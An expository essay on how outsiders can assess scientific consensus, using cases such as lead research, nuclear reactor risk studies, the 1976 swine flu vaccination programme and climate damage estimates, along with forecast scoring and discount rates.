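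Lead research would have passed Vladimir_M's test of solvable problems, because researchers could do useful work such as comparing children with different exposures. It would have failed his stake test, and this would have been clear without any investigation, because Kehoe testified openly as the industry's expert. Vladimir_M thinks commercial influence is most dangerous when sponsors have enough status to present such an arrangement as useful cooperation.

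American regulators began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s, after a court rejected the manufacturers' objections. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 about a decade later. Can makers also stopped using lead solder in most food cans during those years, so the change in petrol was not the only cause. But lead levels could not have fallen so far if most of the lead had been natural.

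Needleman's own studies linked lead to lower IQ in children, and the lead industry attacked him for them, so his account of the two men's characters may be one-sided. However, the fall in blood lead is strong evidence that Patterson was right.

### Manufactured dissent

An industry that can no longer rely on a favourable consensus may pay for disagreement instead. Tobacco companies, for example, funded studies that questioned whether smoking causes lung cancer. Such dissent can delay action even if it convinces very few scientists.

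Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that some dissent also harms research, by making scientists repeatedly answer poor objections and frightening them away from certain topics. One of their examples is the climate scientist Michael Mann, who had published a graph of past temperatures that showed a sharp recent rise. In 2005 a US congressman demanded details of Mann's funding, data and computer code. Mann had to get legal advice, and replying took time he would rather have spent on research.

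It is hard to say what makes dissent harmful. Biddle and Leuschner discuss what they describe as an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's 2007 report. They argue that neither wanting a particular result nor having a stake in it is enough to make research bad. Scientists usually expect their experiments to turn out a certain way, and those who compete for fame or money may try a wider range of approaches and so make faster progress as a group. People who care only about money or politics are probably harmful, but outsiders can rarely know that someone has no other motive, and some dissenters are sincere.

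Biddle and Leuschner therefore put less weight on motives. They conclude that dissent from a claim harms science if all four of these conditions hold:

- wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences
- the dissenting research violates established standards
- the research protects producers from risk at the public's expense
- the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people

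A risk to producers is, for example, the cost of banning something harmless, while a risk to the public is the harm from allowing something dangerous.

Patterson's dissent was not harmful under these conditions, since he wanted to protect the public. But in 1965 Kehoe's attack on Patterson might also have been judged not harmful under them, because Kehoe had largely set the established standards for research on lead.

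The conditions also miss manufactured alarm. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a study suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, without disclosing that lawyers preparing to sue vaccine makers had paid him. No such link exists, and the scare discouraged vaccination. But Wakefield claimed to be protecting the public, not the producers. Biddle and Leuschner can accept this example because they do not claim that their conditions cover every case. *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a later paper, instead emphasises skewed research and its effective spread to the public, which fits Wakefield well.

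The philosophers Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argue that attempts to identify bad dissent could silence honest critics. People disagree about which standards are right and which consequences are severe, often because they have different values. A scientist who fears that colleagues will accuse her of serving industry may keep a good objection to herself.

Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of whom is a climate scientist, criticized Mann's graph. Biddle and Leuschner call their criticism deeply flawed. But in 2006 a National Research Council panel agreed with the two critics that one of Mann's statistical methods could bias the shape of such a graph. The panel also found that this had made little difference to his results.

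Outsiders can discount manufactured dissent without silencing anyone. Dissent is evidence against a consensus only if it is more likely to appear when the consensus is wrong than when it is right. Tobacco companies had a reason to fund dissenting studies whether the consensus was right or wrong, so the existence of those studies was very weak evidence against it. But if a critic points out a specific error and others can confirm it, the error counts no matter who paid the critic.

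### What a stake can tell an outsider

Nearly every important risk affects somebody's profits or politics, so the stake test flags nearly every field that studies one. Suppose 20 of 100 such fields are dysfunctional, and the test flags 19 of those and 72 of the 80 sound ones. About 21% of the 91 flagged fields are dysfunctional, so a flag barely raises an outsider's estimate above the initial 20%.

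Vladimir_M himself applied the test to climate research in 2011. He thought the ideological stakes raised "a big red flag" and that outsiders should not dismiss contrarians out of hand. He had little doubt that much of the research linking climate change to harms was nonsense, and complained that very few researchers considered possible benefits. He was less sure whether the field had solvable problems, and said he would need to read more before forming a reliable opinion.

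One commenter replied that he had once been sceptical too, but had studied several of the contrarians' main arguments and found that the climate scientists had the better case every time. Another pointed out that people have built cities and planted crops to suit the present climate, so most changes to it are likely to be harmful. Vladimir_M then said he mainly meant far-fetched studies by researchers who bring in climate change because it is fashionable. He could be right about those studies even though the world has continued to warm much as climate scientists projected. The stake test can't distinguish the far-fetched studies from the basic physics, because the same politics surrounds both.

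The test can justify raising an outsider's estimate of the chance that the field would have agreed even if the claim were false. In the earlier example, a field accepts 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its agreement raises a claim's probability from 50% to 86%. If an outsider learns that the field's main funder profits from the field's answer, and therefore doubles the estimated 10% to 20%, the agreement raises the probability only to 75%. The outsider should be less confident in the claim, but still has no reason to believe the opposite.

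How much to adjust trust in a consensus depends on who would benefit from it. If researchers reach a conclusion that hurts their funders, as some of the cardiologists did in the 1989 trial, their agreement deserves more trust.

How far a consensus can be trusted also depends on whether anyone without the same stake can check the results. In 1950 an outsider could have discovered that hardly anyone without industry money was studying lead in people's bodies. This was a much better reason to doubt Kehoe's conclusions about lead than the fact that the Ethyl Corporation profited from them.

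## Checking a field against outcomes

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence a novice can get, and an outsider can check a whole field's record in the same way. This works only if the field's members have made predictions precise enough to score, and if enough of the outcomes are known.

### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster has good calibration if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and three people forecast the rain:

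- Ann says 30% every day.
- Ben says 90% on 20 days, of which 18 turn out wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 turn out wet.
- Carl agrees with Ben about which 20 days look wet, but says 100% on those days and 0% on the rest.

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both qualities. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome,

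$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Ben scores 0.12, Carl 0.14 and Ann 0.21. Carl loses to Ben because he was certain on the 14 days he got wrong, but he still beats Ann, who knew nothing about particular days.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a related method for experts who estimate quantities. *Expert Elicitation* explains that the experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, which come from their own field and have known answers. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and equally often above and below the middle value.

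Suppose Ames and Brandt, the engineers who inspected the dam, each answer 20 questions about other dams. With perfect calibration, 1 true value would fall below the low value, 9 in each of the two middle intervals, and 1 above the high value. Ames's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1. Brandt's are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half the true values fall outside the ranges he expected to contain 90% of them. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is 0.83 for Ames and 0.00014 for Brandt.

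A second score rewards narrow ranges, since experts could otherwise play it safe by giving very wide ones. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores together determine each expert's weight. The second score varies much less between experts than the first, so Brandt's narrow ranges won't make up for his poor first score, and Ames would get nearly all the weight.

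Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that this weighting improved predictions by 43% compared with averaging the experts' middle values. But combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights already improved them by 29%, so most of the gain came from asking people how uncertain they were. In 33 professional studies between 2006 and 2015, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in all but one, though they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

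The calibration questions also have to resemble the question that matters. Ames has shown that he knows the limits of his knowledge about ordinary dams, but not that he can tell a 1-in-100 chance of a burst from a 1-in-1,000 chance.

### Why rare risks are hard to score

Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. After 50 years without a disaster, an outsider who initially trusted them equally should give the second analyst only about a 51% chance of being right. Their Brier scores would differ by about a millionth.

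Climate scientists can compare their projections with new temperature readings every year, and AI forecasting tournaments can include questions about the next few years. But accidents expected about once in a thousand years are too rare for anyone to build a track record of predicting them by waiting.

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts, who put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

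By the mid-1970s the country's commercial reactors had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and none had melted its fuel. This record was only weak evidence that meltdowns were rare. The chance of such a record would be 99% if the true rate were 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, 90% if it were 1 in 2,000, and still 37% if it were 1 in 200.

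### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began a study to estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown despite the lack of accidents to study. His team listed ways an accident could start and what would then have to fail before the fuel melted. They estimated how often each part fails and multiplied the estimates.

For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the two will happen together about once in 100,000 reactor-years, provided the failures are independent. If the earthquakes that break pipes also damage the cooling, so that it fails one time in 10, the two will happen together about once in 10,000 reactor-years. The estimate of total risk will also be too low if it leaves out a way for an accident to start. Rasmussen's team included earthquakes and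 floods, and admitted that nobody could prove their list of causes complete, but they thought an important omission unlikely.

The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project and published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years and that most melts would kill nobody. For 100 plants together, they put the chance of an accident causing 1,000 early deaths at about one in a million a year, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people in an American population centre. They thought their accident probabilities could be off by about a factor of five in either direction.

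Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a committee of outsiders under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the committee praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It thought the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty, according to an NRC summary. It also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms, and that the study was so hard to follow that reviewers struggled to check it. The staff therefore did badly on Longino's norm that a community should respond to its critics.

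Lewis said he had no evidence of bias in either direction. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he said he thought Rasmussen agreed with him about the uncertainty. The electricity industry's research institute disagreed about the bias, arguing that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of about 12, and too optimistic by a factor of 4 at most (*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*).

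### Counting core melts

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis committee reported, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted that accident and three other core melts in the world's power reactors up to the end of 2011, at a Scottish plant in 1967, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years by then, so the rate was about one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years. Because there were so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one per 1,400 reactor-years to one per 13,500.

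If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 everywhere, the expected number of melts would have been 0.74, and the chance of four or more would have been about 0.7%. So the study's figure did not fit the world's reactors as a group. But Rasmussen's team had analysed only American reactors cooled by ordinary water. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that used graphite to moderate the reaction, and the Scottish reactor was cooled by gas. American reactors had one melt in 3,731 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 17%, so one melt would not be surprising.

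The count also depends on which reactors are included and what is treated as a separate accident. Rose and Sweeting left out military and experimental reactors and treated the three melted cores at Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused them. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear accidents, gives 11 melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or 1 in 1,300. In *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, Visualizing Energy gives 10 melts and a rate of 1 in 1,900, but warns that many of these accidents happened early on, often at experimental reactors, and that plants have changed a great deal since.

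Stopping the count just after Fukushima also makes the rate look high. Reactors add about 450 reactor-years a year, so by the end of 2025 they had run for roughly another 6,300 reactor-years without a core melt. Including that time lowers Rose and Sweeting's rate to about one core melt per 5,300 reactor-years.

This supports Lewis's complaint about the error margins, though it doesn't prove that 1 in 20,000 was wrong for the reactors Rasmussen studied. A factor of five would raise the estimate to at most 1 in 4,000, but the American record is compatible with anything from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 147,000.

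Near misses can provide more data. If an emergency pump turns out to have been broken for months, for instance, analysts can calculate how close the plant came to a meltdown. A review of American plants in 1969–1979 found 52 significant events of this kind, according to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry. But analysts have to use a model to decide how near each miss was, so this test may not reveal an error in the model.

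### When the argument itself may be wrong

Rasmussen's team estimated that the worst accident it considered, with 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year. At that rate, the world's current reactors would take more than two million years to produce one such accident.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation like this gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If $D$ is the disaster, $S$ means that the argument is sound and $U$ that it is unsound, the probability that matters is

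$$P(D) = P(S)\,P(D \mid S) + P(U)\,P(D \mid U).$$

Suppose the argument gives a risk of one in a billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is flawed. Then

$$P(D) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in ten million. This is roughly 100 times the original estimate, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it. When the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole, almost all the remaining risk lay outside his calculation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses his figure to make this point to lawyers.

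The chance of a flaw may be even higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a mistake can kill. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a bomb test in the Pacific to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

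Any estimate of the risk if the argument fails is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their example, which gives a total risk of one in a million instead of one in ten million. They concede that we have very little idea what this number should be for the collider. Finding a mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous. For example, an earlier accelerator on Long Island ran for five years on a safety argument that relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then noticed that people could only observe a planet that had survived. They repaired the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

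One objection to the formula is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. Ord and colleagues answer that an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. A second objection is that no argument is ever certain, so the formula might forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that without a mechanism linking pencils to catastrophe, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one.

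Better evidence can also reduce the part of the risk that comes from a flawed argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The physicists who assessed the collider similarly argued both that tiny black holes would evaporate and that, if they didn't, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The gain is smaller if the arguments share an assumption, just as a second expert adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the first.

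### The pandemic that never came

Experts can also get into trouble for giving a warning. In February 1976, an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Up to 500 recruits there had caught it. On 10 March, a committee of experts advised the Center for Disease Control to prepare a vaccine for the whole country, and President Ford announced the programme that month. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December, because the vaccine appeared to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and occasionally kill. The pandemic never came, and many people remember the programme as a fiasco.

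Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed the people involved for *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Most of the committee's members had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, while Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, thought one very likely. No pandemic came that winter. Someone who said 2% had given that outcome a 98% chance, and someone who said 20% had given it an 80% chance. If an outsider had trusted the two equally, the outcome should have raised her confidence in the first only from 50% to 55%. It is much stronger evidence against anyone who was nearly certain of a pandemic.

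Nobody told Ford these numbers. The Center's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" in a memo recommending mass vaccination. Two days after the memo reached Washington, it was unlikely to be read as a warning about a 1-in-10 event. The health secretary, David Mathews, had already told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976." In *Reflections*, their closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg report that Sencer was proud of refusing to give a probability. Many of the scientists thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a personal judgement, particularly in front of laymen.

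The missing numbers greatly affected the expected death toll. Some members may have used their figure for both the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If a million people would have died had both happened, a 2% chance of each implies 400 expected deaths, while a 20% chance of each implies 40,000.

The decision to vaccinate may still have been a mistake, but the absence of a pandemic isn't enough to show that. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, had asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but he got no answer. Sencer's staff had ruled out waiting because air travellers could spread the virus faster than people could become immune. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer should have separated the urgent decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it, and set out in advance what would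 trigger injections.

An outsider can learn more by pooling a field's warnings. If experts correctly give a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated disasters, there is a 12% chance that none will happen. With 50 such warnings the chance is about 0.5%, so if none happened, that would be strong evidence that the experts exaggerate. This check works only if someone wrote down the probabilities beforehand.

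### Rejected mavericks and the speed of correction

In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists said to have been ridiculed by their colleagues and later proved right. People who distrust a consensus often cite such cases, but he thought only about a third of the ten fitted that description. J Harlen Bretz, who argued that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington, endured decades of scorn. But leading chemists competed to work with Svante Arrhenius soon after his examiners had nearly failed him. Alexander guessed that recognition took about ten years on average, and very rarely as long as thirty.

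Alexander's list is weak evidence about how often consensus fails. He examined ten cases, mostly through short biographies, and judged each one himself. The list includes only people who were eventually recognized, so it omits any maverick who was right and is still being ignored. It also doesn't show how many accepted claims were true or how many rejected ideas deserved rejection, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without those numbers.

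Alexander's guess about timing suggests a different test based on how quickly a field corrects its mistakes. Suppose a field accepts 1,000 claims at any time and adopts five false ones a year. If it takes ten years to correct each mistake, about 50 of its claims will be wrong at any moment, compared with about 150 if it takes thirty. Halving the delay therefore reduces the number of false claims as much as halving the rate of new mistakes.

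Delays in correcting errors are hard to measure fairly, because outsiders see only the errors that someone has found. Biologists believed for more than 30 years that humans have 48 chromosomes instead of 46, and during that time their record on the question looked free of error. It can also be unclear when a delay began. Doctors took about 30 years to return to the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, counting from the study that made them drop it. The delay was far shorter if Thagard is right that the evidence was poor until the mid-1980s. And a field that often reverses itself may just be following fashion.

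Past accuracy is the better guide for common events, where forecasters can build up a long record. For rare disasters there is hardly any record, and it is more useful to look at how quickly a field corrects its mistakes, because people can find a mistake in an argument without waiting for the disaster. The Lewis committee corrected Rasmussen's error margins within three years, before the first American power reactor had melted. But the correction came from outsiders whom the NRC had to bring in, after the study's own staff had dismissed some of the same criticism. Even three years would have been too slow in March 1976, when Sencer told Washington it had two weeks to decide.

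## Disagreement about expected impact and priority

The experts who advised the US government about swine flu in 1976 had the same laboratory results. But whether to vaccinate people or store the vaccine also depended on how many people a pandemic would kill, how many of them the vaccine would save, and how bad it would be to harm healthy people with it.

For a single possible harm, the value of acting is roughly

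$$V = p \times h \times w \times r,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm, $h$ its size, $w$ the weight given to the people who would suffer it, and $r$ the share of the expected harm that the action would prevent. Two people who differ only threefold on each of these will differ 81-fold on the value of acting, if all four differences point the same way.

A field's expertise rarely covers all four questions. Ames and Brandt, the engineers who inspected the dam, can estimate the chance of a burst and how far a repair would reduce it. They need someone else to estimate how many people will live in the valley in 30 years. Their opinion counts no more than anyone else's on whether a death in 30 years matters as much as a death today. If they tell a minister that the repair is "urgent", they have answered all four questions, and the minister can't tell which answers come from engineering.

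### The weight of the future

Economists usually weigh future losses with a discount rate. At a rate $d$, a loss $L$ that occurs in $t$ years counts as $L/(1+d)^t$ today. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today at a rate of 1.4%, and about $15 billion at 4.3%. People who agree about the climate can therefore disagree about whether to spend $100 billion now to prevent that loss, because the policy is worth its cost at 1.4% but not at 4.3%.

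The lower rate is the one Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review for the British government. The higher one is close to rates used by William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics. A standard formula splits the rate into parts:

$$d = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of income per person, $\eta$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and $\delta$ is pure time preference, which reduces the weight of people's welfare merely because they live later. Stern's discount rate of 1.4% comes from a $\delta$ of 0.1%, an $\eta$ of 1 and growth of 1.3%. A $\delta$ of 1.5%, an $\eta$ of 2 and growth of 1.4% would give 4.3%. The two growth rates, which are the part economists are trained to forecast, are nearly the same.

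Economists who prefer higher discount rates argue that the rates should reflect what other investments earn. If those investments earn 4.3% a year, society could leave future people better off by investing its money there than by spending it on an expensive climate policy. This is a good argument if somebody will invest the money and pass on the proceeds a century later. Those who prefer lower rates reply that future people can't bargain in today's markets, and that being born later is no reason to care less about them.

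The parameter $\eta$ also affects how much weight distant people get. With an $\eta$ of 1, losing $100 is as bad for someone who earns $1,000 a year as losing $5,000 is for someone who earns $50,000. An estimate that adds up dollars without this adjustment gives little weight to harm in poor countries.

Economists partly agree on discount rates. *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan, 2021) cites a survey of experts by Moritz Drupp and others that found a median rate of 2% and wide support for rates between 1% and 3%. But a $1 trillion loss a century from now is worth $370 billion today at 1% and $52 billion at 3%, so a funder who accepts the consensus still faces a sevenfold range of present values.

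The chosen rate of pure time preference can matter more than large disagreements about climate damage. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, experimented with DICE, Nordhaus's model for calculating how far the world should cut emissions. Halving the rate from 3% to 1.5% increased the recommended cuts more than replacing a group of experts' middle estimates of damage with their pessimistic ones.

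### When the evidence is sufficient

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't settle the probabilities and harms without value judgments, so values affect more than the weight given to each harm. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

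If accepting a false claim would cost $L_a$ and rejecting a true one would cost $L_r$, the expected cost of accepting is lower once the claim's probability exceeds

$$\frac{L_a}{L_a + L_r}.$$

If wrongly calling a drug safe would be 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the manufacturer needs to be 99% sure that it is safe before selling it. With belt buckles, selling a defective batch might be only as bad as withholding a good one, in which case the manufacturer needs to be just over 50% sure that the batch is good.

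Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report that a drug has a 97% chance of being safe and let others decide whether to use it. This is practical because the same result can serve many users. A doctor treating a dying patient might accept 97%, while someone choosing a headache pill would not.

Rudner had expected this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports 97% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. Heather Douglas's version of the argument is harder to avoid, because values affect the work before anyone has a probability to report. In her dioxin example, pathologists had to classify borderline slides of rat liver before they could calculate a cancer rate. They could report the rate with every borderline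 slide counted as a tumour and again with none, which would show a regulator how much the rate depends on those slides. But a large study involves hundreds of such choices, and nobody can report every combination, since even 20 borderline slides can be classified in more than a million ways.

Jeffrey's advice therefore reduces the influence of scientists' values without eliminating it. A minister who receives a probability can at least apply her own standard of proof, which she can't do if she hears only that the drug is "safe".

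### What would 3°C of warming cost?

Estimates of climate damage contain many such choices. In the early 1990s Nordhaus asked a group of experts how much world output would fall if the planet warmed by 3°C by 2090. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, described both the range of answers and the gap between disciplines as enormous. Roughgarden and Schneider printed the answers of the 18 people who completed this part of the survey:

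| Group | Average best estimate of the loss |
|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% |

The apparent disagreement between disciplines in these averages rests on very few people. The individual answers suggest that the first row averages the estimates of two natural scientists (21% and 5%), and the second averages those of three people (one of 16.3% and two below 2%).

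Some of the disagreement was about what counts as damage. According to Roughgarden and Schneider, people who expected large losses tended to say that more of them would be in things the national accounts leave out, such as the extinction of species. Neither biology nor economics can fully determine what a species is worth in dollars.

The average of all 18 answers was 3.6%. In later work Nordhaus used a trimmed mean, which drops the three highest and three lowest answers. For this survey it comes to about 1.8%. Both natural scientists were among the three highest. *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2020) argues that such surveys diluted scientists' extreme warnings with economists' optimism. Trimming did remove the warnings, but the plain average was more than twice what the mainstream economists believed. It isn't obvious that the two scientists should have counted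 for more, since they presumably knew more than the economists about what warming does to forests but less about how farmers and factories adapt.

Nordhaus's own figure for the loss in the original DICE model was 1.33%. He had calculated a loss of 0.25% for the United States, raised it to 1% to cover what he couldn't measure, and added another third because other countries are more vulnerable. About four-fifths of the figure was therefore judgement. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the whole spread of the survey's answers into DICE instead, the average recommended carbon tax for 1995 rose from about $5 to $40 per ton of carbon. They attributed only a third of the increase to the experts' higher average estimate, and the rest to the way the model responds to the few very bad outcomes.

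For the 2021 survey, Howard and Sylvan invited 2,169 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals, and 738, about a third, took part. Their median estimate of the loss from 3°C of warming by 2075 was 5% of world output and their mean was 8.5%, while a recent version of the DICE model gave 2.1%. One reason for the gap may be that economists can allow for dangers that models omit. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) points out that economists' empirical estimates typically assume the climate will pass no tipping points before 2100. But the economists most worried about the climate may also have been more willing to take part in the survey.

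Howard and Sylvan dropped the top and bottom 5% of answers, although in their previous survey they had cut only at the 99th percentile. One of their reasons was that the extreme answers implied much larger losses than the published literature. That is a sensible reason if those respondents had misread the question, but a worse one if the survey is supposed to find out whether the literature is too optimistic. They report that dropping these answers changed the median little, which is partly why they preferred it to the mean.

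A 5% loss means the world would be 5% poorer than it would have been without the warming. Howard and Sylvan's dollar figures imply that output would still more than triple between 2025 and 2075. Even so, 74% of the economists said that "immediate and drastic action is necessary", and two-thirds thought the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would probably exceed the costs.

The estimates from the economists Howard and Sylvan surveyed don't show that the benefits of holding warming to 2°C would exceed the costs in 2075 alone. They thought the policy would cost about 4% of output that year. If damage rises smoothly between the temperatures they were asked about, the policy would reduce that year's damage from about 5% of output to about 2.5%, saving less than it cost. Most of the benefit would come later, since they expected unchecked warming to reach 5°C and cost 10% of output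 in 2130. Howard and Sylvan warn against comparing the cost and damage estimates directly, because they describe different scenarios. Still, someone who cares little about 2130 could accept all these estimates and oppose the policy.

### A retracted estimate

Much larger estimates are possible if warming slows growth year after year. If an economy grows by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, after 50 years it will be 22% smaller than it would have been.

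In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that used past data from regions within countries to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. They projected that by about 2050 incomes would be 19% lower than without climate change, even if emissions fell sharply and immediately. The press release, quoted in The Honest Broker's *Too Big to Fail* (2025), put the damage at six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors based its updated damage scenarios on the paper.

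In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the paper (Retraction Watch, 2025). According to the first, the paper's projected loss for 2100, 62% of world output, was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, but removing Uzbekistan, whose data contained anomalies, brought the result into line with them. In the second, Christof Schötz argued that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, because regions in the same economic zone tend to boom and slump together. Such regions provide less evidence than their number suggests, as do experts who share the same mistakes. Schötz thought that correcting for this would leave the results statistically insignificant.

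Kotz and his colleagues broadly agreed with the criticisms. Their revised analysis gave a loss of 17%, down from 19%, with a wider range of uncertainty. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, saying they would submit a new version. The small change in the estimate doesn't show that the errors were harmless, because the authors had revised both the data and the method. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored many strong correlations.

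In *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) tried to replicate an influential compilation of damage estimates by the economist Richard Tol. They found many errors in it and ended up with only 36 usable estimates from 27 studies. These errors were in the economics, so they don't affect the evidence that people are warming the planet, but they show how weak the evidence about severity can be compared with the physics.

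### The same physics with different priorities

People can also accept the same climate science and give climate change very different priorities. In 2022 John Halstead completed a report of more than 400 pages on climate change, as part of the research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead calls climate change one of the world's most important problems, but thinks an extra dollar or hour would do more good if spent on engineered pandemics, advanced AI or nuclear war. He is a longtermist, meaning that he thinks influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and he does not discount welfare just because it comes later. He gives these other risks priority even though some of the carbon dioxide we emit will stay in the air for hundreds of thousands of years.

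He thought current policies would most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming, with a 5% chance of 4°C. Studies that add up the damage to farming, health and other sectors suggested that 4°C would cost about 5% of world output. He gave less weight to studies of total output, some of which found losses of around 25%, because he distrusted their statistical assumptions. His best guess was that climate change had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of permanently ruining humanity's future, mainly by contributing to a war between great powers, and he struggled to get the estimate above 1 in 1,000.

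Halstead's ranking also depends on how much other people already spend. If each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of it, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending. So if the world spends $1 trillion a year on climate change and $10 billion on another risk, an extra dollar does equal good in both places when the other risk is 100 times smaller. Halstead at first described an even larger gap in spending, but he agreed to amend the passage after a reader pointed out that governments had already spent billions on defence against biological attacks.

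Halstead's most persistent critic objected to the report's omissions, though he said he disputed little of what it claimed. Halstead had examined food, conflict, crime and other dangers mostly one at a time, and the critic thought one could trigger another, for example if failed harvests led to a financial crisis and then a war. Halstead replied that he had covered all the important links, and asked for a concrete scenario. The critic sketched one and admitted that it was incomplete.

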